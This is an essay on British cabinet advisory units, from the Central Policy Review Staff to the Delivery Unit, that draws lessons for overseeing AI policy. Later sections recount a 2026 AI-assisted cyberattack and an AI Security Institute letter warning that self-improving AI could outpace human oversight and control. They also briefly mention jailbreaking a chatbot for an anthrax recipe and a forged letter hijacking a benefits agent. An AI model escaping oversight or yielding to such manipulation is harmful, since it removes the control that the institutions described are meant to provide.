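The most controversial of those studies began when the Foreign Secretary asked for a review of what Britain needed from its diplomats and other staff abroad. Several years had passed since the last review, and the country had settled the question of its membership of the European Community. Hansard's *Her Majesty's Government Overseas* records that the Foreign Secretary had the prime minister's agreement and gave the job to Berrill. Earlier reviews had dealt mainly with the Diplomatic Service. ODI's *British Aid Administration and the Central Policy Review Staff Report* (1978) notes that the Think Tank had a much wider brief, and its report also covered the administration of overseas aid.

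The staff's review of Britain's overseas representation came out in 1977. The staff proposed major changes, including abolishing the British Council, which promotes British culture and education abroad, and merging the Diplomatic Service with the home civil service. In the debate recorded in Hansard as *CPRS Review of Overseas Representation*, one peer, a former chairman of the British Council, counted 21 chapters, 19 annexes and 442 pages. He found "some very odd ideas" in the report and compared it to a many-headed monster.

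David Owen, by then Foreign Secretary, told MPs in a written answer in November that the report was complex and that he had no plans to make a statement on it (Hansard, 1977). According to Hansard, he said in December that the institutions under review and their staffs had written to him about it, as had people in industry, commerce, universities, the arts and the Church. The government was still considering the matter the following May (Hansard, 1978). Britain kept the British Council and a separate Diplomatic Service, and still has both.

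The uproar is weak evidence of whether the recommendations were good, since many of the people protesting had jobs or institutions to protect. But it illustrates the former Labour minister's question of 1970. Owen was the politician best placed to argue for the report in cabinet, but he ran the main department it criticised and hadn't commissioned it.

A unit that could only challenge would have given the British Council's supporters less to attack, but it might also have achieved very little. It could have asked the Foreign Office why Britain needed each of its posts now that it belonged to the Community, and the Foreign Office could have responded by closing some, sharing others or making a better case for keeping them. But the Foreign Office already had inspectors who regularly reviewed its staffing, so it would probably have had an answer ready. The Foreign Secretary who asked for the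 review apparently wanted more than a challenge, and it is hard to see how an outside body could have met that request without recommending something.

### Heath, Wilson and Callaghan

According to Davis, the staff had great influence for its first two years under Heath, then gradually became one source of analysis among several, and was on the sidelines in Heath's last weeks in office. It could be irreverent in its early years. The MP who wanted a minister for it said that Rothschild had told an audience that he and his colleagues were studying where the government had kept to its election manifesto but ought not to have done. The MP asked whether this was suitable work for civil servants. Heath defended it, which a less confident prime minister might not have done, since governing parties strongly dislike being told to break their promises.

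Harold Wilson inherited the staff in March 1974. He told MPs that it would carry out the same functions as before and that Rothschild would stay. Hansard (1974) records laughter when he said that it had done a remarkably successful job for the previous government. Wilson also wanted his own "eyes and ears in Whitehall", a phrase quoted in the History of Government blog's *Filling the hole in the centre* (2024), and set up a Policy Unit at No. 10. He described its duties as entirely different from those of the staff.

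According to The National Archives, the staff's oversight of general strategy had become more and more intermittent, and after early 1974 it dealt with separate and often unrelated topics. The published reports fit this description. Ten of the thirteen date from 1974 to 1978, when Labour governed for all but the first two months. Some were about problems that several departments shared, such as *A Joint Framework for Social Policies* (1975), but others covered power station equipment, vandalism and services for young children, which seem to have little in common. A staff that works this way can do useful work on each topic, but it is less able to tell cabinet that two government policies conflict, because it may not be working on either.

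Blackstone and Plowden describe James Callaghan, who followed Wilson in 1976, as the easiest prime minister to work for. He never pretended to know all the answers and liked getting advice from different people. This improvement came without any change to the staff's constitution, which offered no protection against a less receptive prime minister.

### Thatcher's file on the staff

Thatcher came to power in 1979. According to Blackstone and Plowden, one of her early actions was to demand a list of the staff's contacts outside government, although such contacts were much of the reason for having the staff. For a while the staff tried to keep out of her way and largely stopped working on economic policy.

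It couldn't do so for long. The prime minister's office kept a file on the staff from December 1981 to July 1983, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government machinery* (2013) summarises some of the papers in it. The first is the staff's reply to Thatcher's request for a programme of work to help the government develop its strategy for the next five years. She discussed the programme with Ibbs and the Cabinet Secretary, Robert Armstrong, in January 1982. By the end of the year the staff had worked on unemployment, trade unions and state monopolies, which were among the subjects she cared about most.

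The CPRS's work was poorly received. In early September 1982 Thatcher's economic adviser, Alan Walters, wrote that virtually all the proposals in the unemployment study had "appeared before" and that they lacked precision. In October Thatcher was unhappy with proposals on trade unions and pensions and critical of the report on state monopolies. In November the Policy Unit sent her a minute on the staff's shortcomings. She wrote on another paper that the staff had "far too many" people for what they were doing, and a few days later she told Armstrong and Sparrow that she was not happy with the way the CPRS was working. On Christmas Eve she and Sparrow discussed cutting it.

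These papers come from the prime minister's own office, so they are good evidence of what Thatcher and her advisers thought but poor evidence of what other ministers did. They still suggest that the staff had moved a long way from Jellicoe's description. Thatcher was discussing the programme of work with officials and judging the results, and when she criticised the staff, she treated it as a supplier of policy ideas. Walters complained that the staff's own plans were stale, not that it had missed a flaw in the Employment Department's plans.

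In a Cabinet Office minute of 17 November, an official whom Thatcher had asked to think of new tasks for the staff wrote that the government still needed a "central capacity" to weigh competing programmes against each other. Twelve years earlier, Jellicoe had given much the same reason for creating the staff.

### The 1982 spending paper

By then the staff had written the paper that damaged it most. The Treasury, which was trying to control public spending over the long term, asked it to set out the major options for cuts. According to the London Review of Books, the staff hastily drew up a list that included ending state funding of higher education fees and dismantling the National Health Service.

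A briefing for Thatcher on 10 September refers to the "mauling" that the staff's paper, almost certainly the one on spending, had received at cabinet, and suggests that the staff's morale was probably bruised. Somebody leaked the contents of the spending paper, and Thatcher announced that the government did not intend to adopt any of the options. The reviewer in the London Review of Books suspects that the leaker hoped to put her off measures that attracted her.

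The staff had answered a question from the Treasury about where large savings could come from, and a list of very large savings will include the health service because much of the money goes there. This was not a proposal in the ordinary sense. But a list of options counts as origination if ministers can adopt one directly, and the public certainly read this one as a set of plans. The claim that "the government's Think Tank has suggested dismantling the NHS" was very harmful because it was accurate enough.

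The staff could fairly easily have confined itself to challenge here. The Treasury could have written its own list of savings, and the staff could have said which were realistic, which would push costs onto another department, and what ministers had overlooked. A leak of that paper would still have embarrassed the government by revealing the same list, but the blame would have fallen on the Treasury, which was strong enough to survive it.

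### Why the staff closed

Thatcher announced the closure after winning the June 1983 election. In a written answer (Hansard, 1983), she called the staff a valuable source of analysis and collective advice, and said other bodies now served its purposes satisfactorily. Departments had set up or expanded their own policy units, and the Cabinet Office secretariat did more to prepare issues for ministers to discuss together. No. 10 also had a Policy Unit, and special advisers gave ministers general advice. The staff's chief scientist kept his job under a new title.

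Most of these replacements did something different from what Jellicoe had described. Departmental policy units helped ministers with their own subjects, where they already had plenty of help. A Labour peer had wondered in 1970 whether each department would invent its own capability unit. The Policy Unit worked for the prime minister. The secretariat served the whole cabinet, but Jellicoe had thought it unequipped for this kind of analysis, and it still had to keep the trust of the departments whose disputes it minuted. Special advisers were the most plausible substitute. A good one could read another minister's paper and tell her own minister what was wrong with it, but she would normally judge it from her own minister's point of view, so the usual result would be better-informed negative coordination.

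Money doesn't explain the decision well either. The same answer estimates that the staff cost about £800,000 in its first year and £1.1 million in its last full year, at 1983 prices. The total over twelve years was about £11 million. The cost had risen by about 40% in real terms since Thatcher's first year, which makes her remark about staff numbers easier to understand. But she could have shrunk the staff without closing it, and had already begun to discuss doing that.

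Blackstone and Plowden attribute the staff's end mainly to Thatcher herself. In their account, she wanted a narrower range of advice, which made its abolition almost inevitable. They write that before the election she told cabinet the staff was of no use to her and asked whether anyone's experience was different, and nobody contradicted her.

Ministers may have stayed silent about the closure simply because most of them wouldn't miss the staff. Perhaps nobody dared to defend it, but ministers quite often defend things they value against prime ministers. Over the staff's life as a whole, their interest in it was half-hearted, even though its reports were generally good, so it relied on the prime minister more than it wanted to. Blackstone and Plowden, who had worked there and had reason to be fond of it, give a convincing account of Thatcher, but her hostility explains why the staff closed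 in 1983 better than it explains why so few people in cabinet had come to depend on it by then.

### Design and politics

The staff's design was flawed because it gave no one the job of speaking for the staff. The flaw was visible within weeks of the White Paper, and Heath declined to correct it when an MP gave him the chance. The staff had no minister of its own and no group of ministers who regularly used its briefs, so its standing depended on whoever was prime minister. A different prime minister would only have delayed the consequences.

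The lack of terms of reference had more mixed effects. It let Rothschild build an unusual staff quickly and do work that no committee would have thought to authorise, but it also left his successors no grounds to refuse a bad job. If the staff had been required to brief cabinet on every major proposal, Berrill could have argued that a 442-page review of embassies would take too many people away from that work, and Sparrow could have told the Treasury to write its own list of cuts.

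Politics, including the leak and Thatcher's dislike of independent advice, also explains much of what happened to the staff. A ban on proposals might have spared the staff its two worst episodes and the comparison with the Policy Unit, which it was bound to lose once Thatcher wanted ideas she agreed with. But she still wouldn't have wanted criticism, and she might have closed the unit sooner if it had nothing else to offer her.

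The staff was sometimes a rival to departments, but officials learned to work with it, and relations with the civil service turned out better than expected. It recruited half its members from among these officials, which may have helped. The good relations are weak evidence against the claim that departments will share their drafts only with a body that isn't a rival, because they don't show how much departments held back.

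In 1997, with a Labour government likely, Plowden considered what a new Think Tank should look like. A semi-independent one, free to ask subversive questions, might seem to threaten the prime minister's authority, but one too close to the prime minister would find it hard to think independently. Plowden's "bold option" was to strengthen the prime minister's Policy Unit and also create a separate staff that would range widely, question and think. Britain had a similar arrangement from 1974 to 1983, when the Policy Unit existed alongside the Central Policy Review Staff. Thatcher then decided that she needed only one of them and kept the Policy Unit, which worked for her.

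## Ministerial demand

Ministerial demand is ministers' willingness to ask for a unit's advice, read it and act on it. By 1983 ministers had so little demand for the Central Policy Review Staff's advice that nobody in cabinet spoke up when Thatcher said the staff was no use to her. A unit that can only challenge proposals needs demand even more than the Review Staff did, because its work has an effect only if a minister uses its objections.

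### What counts as demand

A prime minister's patronage can look much like ministerial demand. A unit that the prime minister backs gets staff, papers and invitations to meetings. Other ministers are polite to it because they want to stay on good terms with the prime minister, but they may never read its briefs. The difference becomes clear when the prime minister leaves office or loses interest, because ministers who rely on a unit will defend it.

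Formal authority can force ministers to deal with a unit they would rather avoid. When Grenada's Secretary to the Cabinet returns a submission, the ministry has to do more work on it, even if no minister wanted the Secretary's opinion. High rank probably helps less than one might expect. In 2009 the Cabinet Office had six officials of permanent secretary rank, the top grade of the British civil service. Rachel Lomax, a former departmental permanent secretary, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that such titles were a device for motivating people and that she wouldn't attach too much importance to them.

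Demand is also a poor guide to the quality of advice, because ministers can ignore good advice and may welcome a bad paper that supports a decision they have already made.

An observer could look for four signs of demand, all of which can mislead.

| Sign | What to check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions | How many requests the unit gets, and from how many different ministers | A minister may ask for a study to put off a decision |
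| Discussion | Whether ministers in committee respond to the unit's briefs | Committees meet in private, so outsiders may not find out for decades |
| Decisions | Whether a proposal changed after the unit objected | The department may have been about to change it anyway |
| Access | How often the head of the unit sees the head of government | Frequent meetings may reflect patronage alone |

The decisions a unit changes matter most, but they are hard to trace. GAO had to go through the files on 85 American rules to find out what OIRA had changed, and few outsiders could do that for a cabinet paper. The number of different ministers who commission work from the unit is easier to count and harder for a patron to inflate.

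### Why ministers avoid challenge

Suppose the benefits minister brings her plan for an AI agent to cabinet, and a central unit has warned in its brief that her estimate of fraud is far too low. The transport minister believes the brief but has good reasons to keep quiet. Raising the point would embarrass a colleague in front of the prime minister, and he may need her support for his bill next month. It would also help set a precedent for ministers to use the unit's briefs against one another, and the unit will soon be writing one about his bill. Finally, he would have to understand the fraud figures well enough to respond to her reply, which could take an evening, even though parliament will never ask him about benefit fraud.

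The prime minister has especially little time. Jeremy Heywood told the Constitution Committee that the prime minister chaired about twelve cabinet committees as well as cabinet itself. For someone with that schedule, even a sound objection is a burden if it adds a quarter of an hour to each discussion.

Some ministers do want the unit to challenge other departments. Those competing for the party leadership may welcome criticism that damages a rival, but departments would quickly stop cooperating with a unit that supplied it. The finance minister has a more legitimate reason, because she spends much of her time questioning other departments' cost estimates. But if she is the only minister who regularly uses the unit's work, other ministers will start to treat the unit as part of the finance ministry.

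### Why a unit for everyone may have no customer

A unit that serves all ministers can go unused even when all of them would gain from using it. In an invented example, twenty ministers each bring one proposal a year to cabinet, and the unit writes a brief on each proposal. When ministers use a brief, the minister who made the proposal loses 10 in embarrassment and extra work, and the better decision is worth 1 to each of the other nineteen. If ministers use every brief for a year, each gains 19 from the briefs on other people's proposals and loses 10 from the brief on her own, a net gain of 9.

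However, someone has to raise the brief in the meeting. Suppose a minister who does so loses 2 in time and goodwill and gets only 1 back, so every minister leaves it to someone else. If they took turns, each would have to speak about once a year and would still gain 7 overall. But no minister has a reason to take her turn, so the briefs go unused.

The prime minister's position is different because she answers for the government's whole record. If a better decision is worth 5 to her and the drawbacks of speaking amount to 2, she will gladly speak. She then becomes the only person who uses the briefs, and the unit ends up working for her even if its founding document says it serves ministers collectively. This is roughly what happened to the Central Policy Review Staff, in which other ministers took only a half-hearted interest.

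The numbers leave out a lot, including friendships and the possibility that a minister thinks it is her duty to speak. But they suggest a remedy, which is for the chair to routinely ask the proposing minister to answer the brief. Nobody then has to volunteer, and most of the downside of speaking disappears.

Some prime ministers would use such a routine more than others. Gus O'Donnell, who worked with both John Major and Tony Blair, told the Constitution Committee that Major had a very collegiate style and used cabinet committees that way, whereas Blair strongly emphasised stocktakes and delivery. A unit that briefed committees would probably have been busier under Major.

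### The No. 10 Policy Unit

The No. 10 Policy Unit has always had a prime minister who wanted its work. When Thatcher abolished the Central Policy Review Staff in 1983, she kept the Policy Unit, and some of the Review Staff's people moved to it. Every prime minister since Harold Wilson had kept the unit up to its fiftieth anniversary in 2024, according to the History of Government blog.

Each new prime minister needs the kind of advice the unit gives because, unlike other senior ministers, a prime minister has no department to provide it. Wilson wanted advice on the short to medium term that was politically aligned with him, and the unit's first head, the academic Bernard Donoughue, recruited people from outside the civil service to supply it. Donoughue wondered in his diary what would happen to the unit when Wilson left, but James Callaghan kept it. Thatcher came from the other party, but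 within a week of her taking office in May 1979, her principal private secretary had written a note on what she would use the unit for.

David Willetts, who worked in the unit under Thatcher, listed seven things it did. One was advising her on the papers that departments sent her, which is a form of challenge. Another was considering issues that were unlikely to be raised through the machinery between departments, which partly addresses the problem of proposals that are never made. But Willetts also called the unit a small creative think tank and a "grand suggestions box", so it originated policy too. Sarah Hogg, who ran it for Major, said it tried to provide both "grit and oil in the government machine". A unit that could only challenge would mostly add friction, so ministers would find it harder to like.

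The unit's long life is good evidence that prime ministers want something like it, but weaker evidence that it has improved their decisions, and the anniversary account comes from a researcher in residence at No. 10. The unit has also changed a great deal. In 2001 Blair merged it with his Private Office to form a Policy Directorate under Heywood. At various times its staff have been all special advisers, all civil servants, or a mixture.

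The History of Government blog attributes the Policy Unit's survival to its being "sufficiently elastic", which seems right. Prime ministers keep it because they can turn it into whatever they need. A challenge unit would take some risk in copying this, since a prime minister who can reshape a unit at will can also stop it from asking questions she dislikes. Serving the prime minister also doesn't create demand among other ministers, who pay attention to the Policy Unit largely because it works for the prime minister.

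### The Strategy Unit's commissions

The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, which existed from 2002 to 2010, relied on commissions. Blair formed it from two units, the Performance and Innovation Unit and the Forward Strategy Unit. Both were in the Cabinet Office, but the Constitution Committee's evidence shows that the first reported to the prime minister. The Strategy Unit was also close to Blair, and its director, Geoff Mulgan, was for a time his head of policy too.

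Large projects generally began with a question that the prime minister wanted answered, often after discussions with the departments concerned. A team of civil servants and outsiders then worked on it for several months. Projects often had a sponsor minister, who monitored the work and gave the team access to the department that would have to act on the results. The energy minister, Brian Wilson, for instance, chaired the advisory group for the energy review that the Performance and Innovation Unit began in 2001. Having a sponsor meant that at least one politician had a reason to want the report to succeed.

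*Private Action, Public Benefit* (2002), a report on charity law, did succeed. Blair had asked for the review in 2001. English law still defined charity largely by a list of good causes in a statute of 1601. The unit proposed a modern list, a rule that every charity must benefit the public, and a new legal form designed for charities. The Home Office, which was then responsible for charities, consulted the public and in 2003 accepted most of the recommendations. It rejected one that would have let charities trade without setting up a separate company. Parliament passed the Charities Act in November 2006, and charities in England and Wales could start using the new legal form in 2013, more than two years after the unit closed.

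The report lasted because a department took it over and turned it into a bill. Being commissioned would not have been enough on its own, as the Central Policy Review Staff found with its review of British representation abroad. But reforming a four-century-old law embarrassed nobody in cabinet, so this is a fairly easy case. It doesn't show that a sponsor would have protected a report that attacked a colleague's favourite scheme.

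When ministers commission work from a unit, their demand for it is real but easily lost. The Strategy Unit survived Blair's departure in 2007, but the coalition government closed it in 2010.

### Four days in November 2026

Events can create demand much faster than any arrangement of sponsors can. Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026 with mainly domestic priorities, and Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that week that he would have to balance them against an increasingly tense geopolitical environment. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI then seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him. He gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet, but later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to do it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

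On the evening of Thursday 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions to around 20 million people, took its online services down after a cyberattack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident* reports that regular payments continued but claimants couldn't sign in to their accounts. On Saturday Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind.

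On Sunday he received a four-page letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. De Zoete and Burnikell's (2026) *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. The directors were highly uncertain but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

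On Monday Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees. He said the speed and nature of the attack on DWP indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he did next. The table of signs helps to sort the list:

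- He gave AISI a commission with a deadline, to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
- He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.
- He ordered an investigation of the attack, asked DWP to take forward an expert-led review of the lessons, and asked the Cabinet Secretary to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.
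- The government would amend its cyber security bill to promise a review of whether the new rules should cover government services.

The commission and the access that AISI had that weekend are clear signs of demand. There is much less evidence that decisions changed. The amendment, for example, would commit the government only to consider applying to itself the rules it was about to impose on hospitals and water companies. No. 10 also mentioned £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but that money was almost certainly not a response to the attack, because Budgets take longer than a weekend to prepare.

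### What the attack did and what it left open

The attack seems to have done more than the letter to get the prime minister's attention, since he was already telephoning the heads of AI companies the day before he received AISI's letter. The hearing probably mattered too. It was his first before the Liaison Committee, and he would have needed something to say to that many senior MPs about the biggest story of the week. Tom Ough wrote in UnHerd, as quoted by The Week, that it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. This is plausible, but it is a commentator's guess about what Burnham was thinking.

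He had already told the House of Commons on 9 September that AI posed risks to national security, and said that Narayan's place in cabinet had "lifted the level of the conversation", as LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports. The attack seems to have turned AI from one of his concerns into his main one.

The attack and AISI's letter concerned somewhat different risks. Attackers had used AI tools against a department's computers, and much of the remedy for that is better cyber defence. AISI's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones with no human involvement. Burnham came to the subject because of the attack and left the hearing talking mostly about recursive self-improvement. AISI had the right letter at the right time, but if demand depends on events, the next one could just as easily draw a prime minister towards a smaller risk, because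 the risks that cause dramatic incidents are not always the most serious.

A few days can't show whether the demand will last. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what solving it would take, and gradually loses interest. Prime ministers follow the public's attention fairly closely. By early December the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had restored its main online benefits platform and found no evidence that customers' data had been lost, according to its *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*. The recovery removes a daily reminder of the problem. According to The Week, Burnham's first four months suggest that his timetable could shift dramatically.

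The record also doesn't distinguish ministerial demand from patronage, since the prime minister himself did nearly everything in it. Better evidence would be the health or transport minister asking AISI for advice in an ordinary month, with no attack under way. It is also unclear how far Burnham sought the letter. No. 10 says he asked AISI to publish it, which doesn't establish that he asked AISI to write it.

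The letter was also easy for a prime minister to welcome because it concerned private companies and the pace of a technology, and criticised no minister's proposal. Amodei, whose company builds the models in question, promptly endorsed Burnham's remarks (Vanguard, 2026). Burnham's response was politically risky because it put him at odds with President Trump, but it embarrassed none of his own ministers. None of the transport minister's reasons for keeping quiet applied. It would be harder for a prime minister to welcome AISI's findings if they showed that a department's AI agent was unsafe a month after its minister had promised savings from it.

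### Whether good work creates its own demand

People who run advisory units often hope that good work will bring ministers to them. AISI is a useful test because its work was public well before the prime minister took it up. In December 2025 it published its Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the report as "not intended to make policy recommendations", but its figures were striking. AI models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and the length of some cyber tasks they could complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to under five months, according to IT Pro's *AI could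 soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

Other people were also giving warnings, so a prime minister who wanted to know about AI and cyberattacks already had plenty of information before 26 November. In October the Defence Secretary told the public to prepare for cyber incidents that could cut off water, phones and the internet. In November the head of the National Cyber Security Centre said he expected AI-powered malware to feature in attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028.

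By most accounts, funding had not yet put AISI's expertise at the centre of the prime minister's thinking either. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, which implies that the British government was spending something like $80 million a year on AISI.

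This counts against the simple version of the claim, but not decisively. Burnham wasn't prime minister when the Trends Report came out, and four months is a short time to absorb a technical subject. The evidence was also getting stronger. AISI's directors wrote in the letter that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". AISI's reputation probably explains why Burnham trusted the letter enough to read it to MPs, even if it doesn't explain why he became interested that week.

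A unit's good work can also attract people it isn't there to serve. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. In September it complained that AISI had left its request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when the committee's members would be away. These MPs wanted AISI's advice before the attack, but they don't run departments.

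Burnham gave much of the credit to Narayan, who he said had raised everyone's understanding of the issues far beyond where it was a few months earlier. Burnham had an obvious reason to praise his own appointee, but the explanation fits the other cases. The Home Office backed the charity report, while the Central Policy Review Staff generally produced good reports but had no minister to speak for them. Ministers seem more likely to act on good work if one of them has taken it up.

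The quality of the work matters most when someone asks for it, because by then there is rarely time to start the research. AISI's directors could send the prime minister four useful pages on a Sunday because their staff had spent three years testing models, including the months when he was focused on other issues.

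## Mandate and staffing

AISI's directors could brief the prime minister in November 2026 because earlier governments had given AISI a task, a budget and permission to hire specialists. A unit's mandate includes the task the government gives it, its reporting line, its access to papers and its powers. The Central Policy Review Staff worked without terms of reference, but a unit that has only the power to challenge needs more of its mandate in writing, because most departments would prefer to show it less of their work and to show it later.

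### The parts of a mandate

The table gives a weak and a strong version of each of seven parts of a challenge-only unit's mandate. A government can choose the strong version of some parts and the weak version of others.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An announcement by the prime minister | An act of parliament |
| Reporting line | A minister whose own proposals it examines | The prime minister, as chair of cabinet |
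| Sight of drafts | The final paper, two days before cabinet | An early draft and its evidence, for a fixed number of days |
| Comments on cabinet papers | A brief for any minister who asks | A page attached to every major paper |
| Publication | Ministers decide, case by case | The unit publishes after a set delay |
| Budget | Yearly, from a department it criticises | Several years, with money for its own tests |
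| End date | None, so ministers can close it at any time | A fixed date, with a review beforehand |

A unit's legal basis mostly determines how hard it is to close. A British prime minister can create a central unit by announcing it, and Thatcher announced the end of the Review Staff in a written answer. Congress created OIRA, the American regulatory review office, in a 1980 law on government paperwork, so a president can't abolish it alone. But its power to review regulations comes mainly from executive orders, which any president can rewrite. A similar arrangement might suit a challenge unit, with a law guaranteeing that it exists and less formal rules governing how it works. However, few prime ministers will use parliamentary time to make permanent a unit that challenges their own policies.

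The reporting line determines who hears about a problem first and who can hold it back. In July 2026 the government moved AISI from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, but the Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and of getting the civil service to use AI, so AISI is now in the same department as the officials promoting the technology. If AISI found that someone could use a forged medical letter to take control of the benefits agent, the finding would embarrass the Cabinet Office as well as the benefits department.

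A right to see drafts is of little use if the department decides when a document becomes a draft, so the right should take effect at a point the department doesn't control. For example, the cabinet secretariat could refuse to put a paper on the agenda until the unit had had it for ten working days. The right should also cover the evidence, so that the unit can check a claim that fraud will fall instead of only asking how the department knows. The spreadsheet behind the claim may show, for example, that the estimate assumes nobody will forge a document.

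If the unit can attach its comments to cabinet papers, ministers will see its objections even when the department would have left them out. The department should see the comments first and have room to reply, because the unit will sometimes be wrong. But this also gives officials a chance to bargain, for example by offering a small concession if the unit drops a paragraph about fraud, and ministers then never hear of the larger problem. Such bargains would be harder to hide if the unit had to list every objection it withdrew and give the reason.

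The public saw AISI's November letter because Burnham asked AISI to publish it, as 10 Downing Street reported. If the person who receives advice also decides whether to publish it, the public will mostly see advice that he likes. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Such secrecy is sensible for a method of extracting an anthrax recipe from a chatbot, but it would be much harder to justify for a finding that a department's AI agent pays the wrong people.

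A unit's budget affects its independence and its evidence, because one that has no money to commission tests has to argue from the figures of the department it is criticising. An end date makes ministers decide whether they still want the unit. It also helps with recruitment, because outsiders can commit to two years more easily than to a career. But a department can hold back an awkward paper until the unit has closed. Temporary bodies sometimes benefit from early reviews. The Frontier AI Taskforce was barely five months old when the government put it on what its successor, the AI Safety Institute, later called "a longer-term basis with a larger mission".

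### The Delivery Unit's targets

The Prime Minister's Delivery Unit had a narrow mandate and a great deal of the prime minister's time. Tony Blair set it up in June 2001 under Michael Barber, who had been an adviser in the education department. Harvard Kennedy School's *Unlocking Social and Economic Growth* quotes Barber describing success in government as 10% choosing the right policy and 90% "relentlessly implementing it". His unit largely left the choice of policy to departments and pressed them to implement it.

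The unit worked from Public Service Agreements, targets that departments had agreed with the Treasury alongside their budgets. According to Civil Service World's *Special delivery*, it covered 17 of these targets in four departments, including the Home Office and the health department, and the departments remained responsible for meeting them. One well-known health target was for hospitals to treat, admit or discharge almost every emergency patient within four hours.

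For each target, the department drew a trajectory, a line showing where the figures needed to be at each stage. The unit compared new data with this line. If the figures fell behind, staff from the unit and officials from the department visited hospitals or schools together to find out why. About twice a year, the unit rated how likely the department was to meet each target, on a four-colour scale from red to green. Blair could then see the ratings side by side, and ministers disliked having several reds.

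He went through the results with the minister and senior officials in regular "stocktake" meetings, which reportedly took up to half a day of his week. Civil Service World quotes the Institute for Government as saying that ministers came to see these meetings as a chance to discuss their difficulties directly with the prime minister. So the unit gave ministers access they wanted in return for being questioned, and a unit that only sends objections to cabinet can't offer them that.

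According to the National Audit Office, the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by mid-2004. Health spending was also rising fast, so it is hard to say how much the pressure contributed. The economist Carol Propper and her colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing England with Scotland, where spending also rose but the targets regime was milder. They found that waiting times for planned treatment fell further in England. This is fairly good evidence that the English regime worked, but it also included published hospital ratings and managers who feared for their jobs, so the Delivery Unit deserves only part of the credit.

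Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, however, described in 2006 how English health bodies had gamed their targets. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of coming in. Some ambulance services recorded a suspiciously large number of journeys just under their eight-minute target. A unit that monitors such figures will see them improve, but it needs other checks to find out whether patients are better off.

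The Institute for Government attributes the unit's success to the stocktakes. After Barber left and the unit moved into the Treasury in 2007, it took on targets shared by several departments, with what the institute calls mixed results. This was the part of the unit's work most like coordinating AI policy. A health secretary can answer for hospital queues, but if three ministries share a red rating, each can blame the other two. The coalition government closed the unit in 2010.

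Foreign governments copied the model. PEMANDU's *2018 Global Delivery report* counts delivery units supporting heads of government in some 25 countries, including Canada and Sierra Leone, which set one up after the Ebola epidemic. PEMANDU grew out of Malaysia's own delivery unit and advises governments on running them, so it has an interest in their popularity. Even if the count is accurate, it measures how much heads of government want such units, not whether the units work.

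Barber's unit is an encouraging example of a unit that challenged departments without making policy, but it had a large advantage because departments had already accepted the target. Nobody could dismiss its questions by saying that four hours was the wrong limit. A unit that questions a new plan usually has no agreed standard to appeal to, so if the benefits minister replies that her backlog matters more than a little extra fraud, the unit can only disagree. Cabinet could set a standard beforehand, for instance by agreeing on the highest rate of wrongly stopped payments it would tolerate from any AI agent. The unit could then ask whether the plan met it.

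### Why the Vaccine Taskforce is a poor model

British ministers often cite the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 as proof of what a small, well-connected team can do. When the government launched its AI Taskforce in July 2026, it said the new unit would learn from the earlier one, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026). Patrick Vallance, who chairs the AI Taskforce, helped set up the Vaccine Taskforce when he was the government's chief scientific adviser.

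Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in medicines, led the Vaccine Taskforce for its first months and reported to the prime minister. Her team chose which vaccines to buy before anyone knew whether they worked, and spread the risk across several types. It also had money for factories and trials. A small panel of ministers could approve a contract quickly, without the usual sequence of departmental and Treasury checks. The government ordered 357 million doses of seven vaccines for a population of about 67 million. In December 2020, Britain became the first country to give the Pfizer vaccine outside a trial.

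Almost none of this applies to a unit that may only challenge. The Taskforce chose the policy, negotiated the contracts and spent the money. If it had only been able to comment on the health department's plans, it might usefully have asked whether the department was relying too much on one kind of vaccine. But someone else would still have had to negotiate with manufacturers such as Pfizer, and the Taskforce was created because the department didn't have enough people who knew how to do that.

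The goal was also unusually simple. Every minister wanted a vaccine as soon as possible, no department had a rival scheme, and progress could be measured by counting doses. The benefits agent involves five ministries with different concerns, and no single measure would settle their disagreements. Fast approval is dangerous in such a case because it saves time by skipping the stage at which someone might object.

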